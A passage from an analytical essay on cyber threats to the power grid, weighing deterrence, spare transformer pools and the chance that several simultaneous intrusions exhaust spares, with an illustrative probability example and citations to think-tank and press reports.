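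The strength of such deterrence changes with politics. *Iran Conflict Heightens Cyber Threats to U.S. Energy Infrastructure*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes a cyber threat to the energy sector that was growing even before the airstrikes of February 2026. Deterrence matters a great deal if defences are unreliable, and a Council on Foreign Relations memorandum described security measures as unlikely to stop a determined and capable adversary.

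The most persuasive answer is that severity is still a good basis for planning, even if the point about risk is right. Nobody can estimate the chance of a catastrophic attack to within a factor of ten, but engineers can count spares and the customers who depend on each machine. If the shorter Lloyd's variant had a 0.5% chance of happening each year, the expected loss of output would be $1.2 billion a year. At 0.05%, it would be about $120 million. The right amount to spend on preventing intrusions depends on which probability is correct. A utility can work out what a spare transformer would achieve without knowing the probability, and the spare also helps after fires and storms, whose frequency is much better known.

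Reducing severity may also make attacks less likely. Johansmeyer argues that an attack is less effective when the victim recovers faster, which gives a state less reason to risk retaliation. This effect could be small, and it would not deter someone who only wants attention. None of this shows that replacement time outweighs every other difference between attacks. The argument supports paying attention to what can be measured, and it would apply equally to black-start drills.

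### Losses that coincide

Finally, easier break-ins can themselves make an attack more severe, because they make several losses more likely to coincide. A utility that loses one transformer may have a spare, but in the earlier example of a shared pool, harm jumped with the first loss that the spares could not cover. After asking seven former officials and security experts about the worst attacks they could imagine, Axios reported in *The Big One* (2026) that AI can turn manageable intrusions into large crises simply by scaling up tools that attackers already have.

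The chance of running out of spares can grow much faster than the number of attacks. Suppose that each intrusion has an independent 20% chance of destroying one transformer, and that the pool still holds five spares. The chance of losing more than five transformers is 0.6% with ten intrusions and nearly 20% with twenty. Doubling the intrusions doubles the average number of losses but makes a shortage about 30 times as likely. These figures are invented, and the 20% is far higher than the public record supports, since no intrusion on record has destroyed a transformer.

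This is the most damaging of the four objections because the strong claim assumes that intrusion affects only how often attacks succeed, while replacement time determines how bad they are. If spares can run out, the number of successful intrusions also affects how long people wait for replacements.

Those who see replacement time as the main driver of severity can fairly reply that simultaneous losses do harm only because replacements are slow. If factories could deliver a large transformer in three weeks, about as long as it takes to move and install a spare, running out of spares would hardly matter. Ease of intrusion and replacement time compound each other, so neither alone determines the outcome, but a shorter lead time would reduce the harm from any number of losses.

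The other good reply is to install an independent protective device at each site, which would lower the 20% chance that an intrusion destroys anything. If that chance fell to 2%, twenty intrusions would have about a 1 in 500,000 chance of exhausting the pool. The gain would be much smaller if all the sites shared the same fault, such as a bad batch of switches, because the losses would no longer be independent.

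Ordinary network security also helps limit simultaneous damage. CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack* argues that the harder it is to get into many critical networks at once, the harder it is to cause simultaneous effects. Sharing warnings between utilities serves this purpose even when the first victim gains nothing from it, because an alert that reaches other companies within hours may prevent the later losses that use up the spares.
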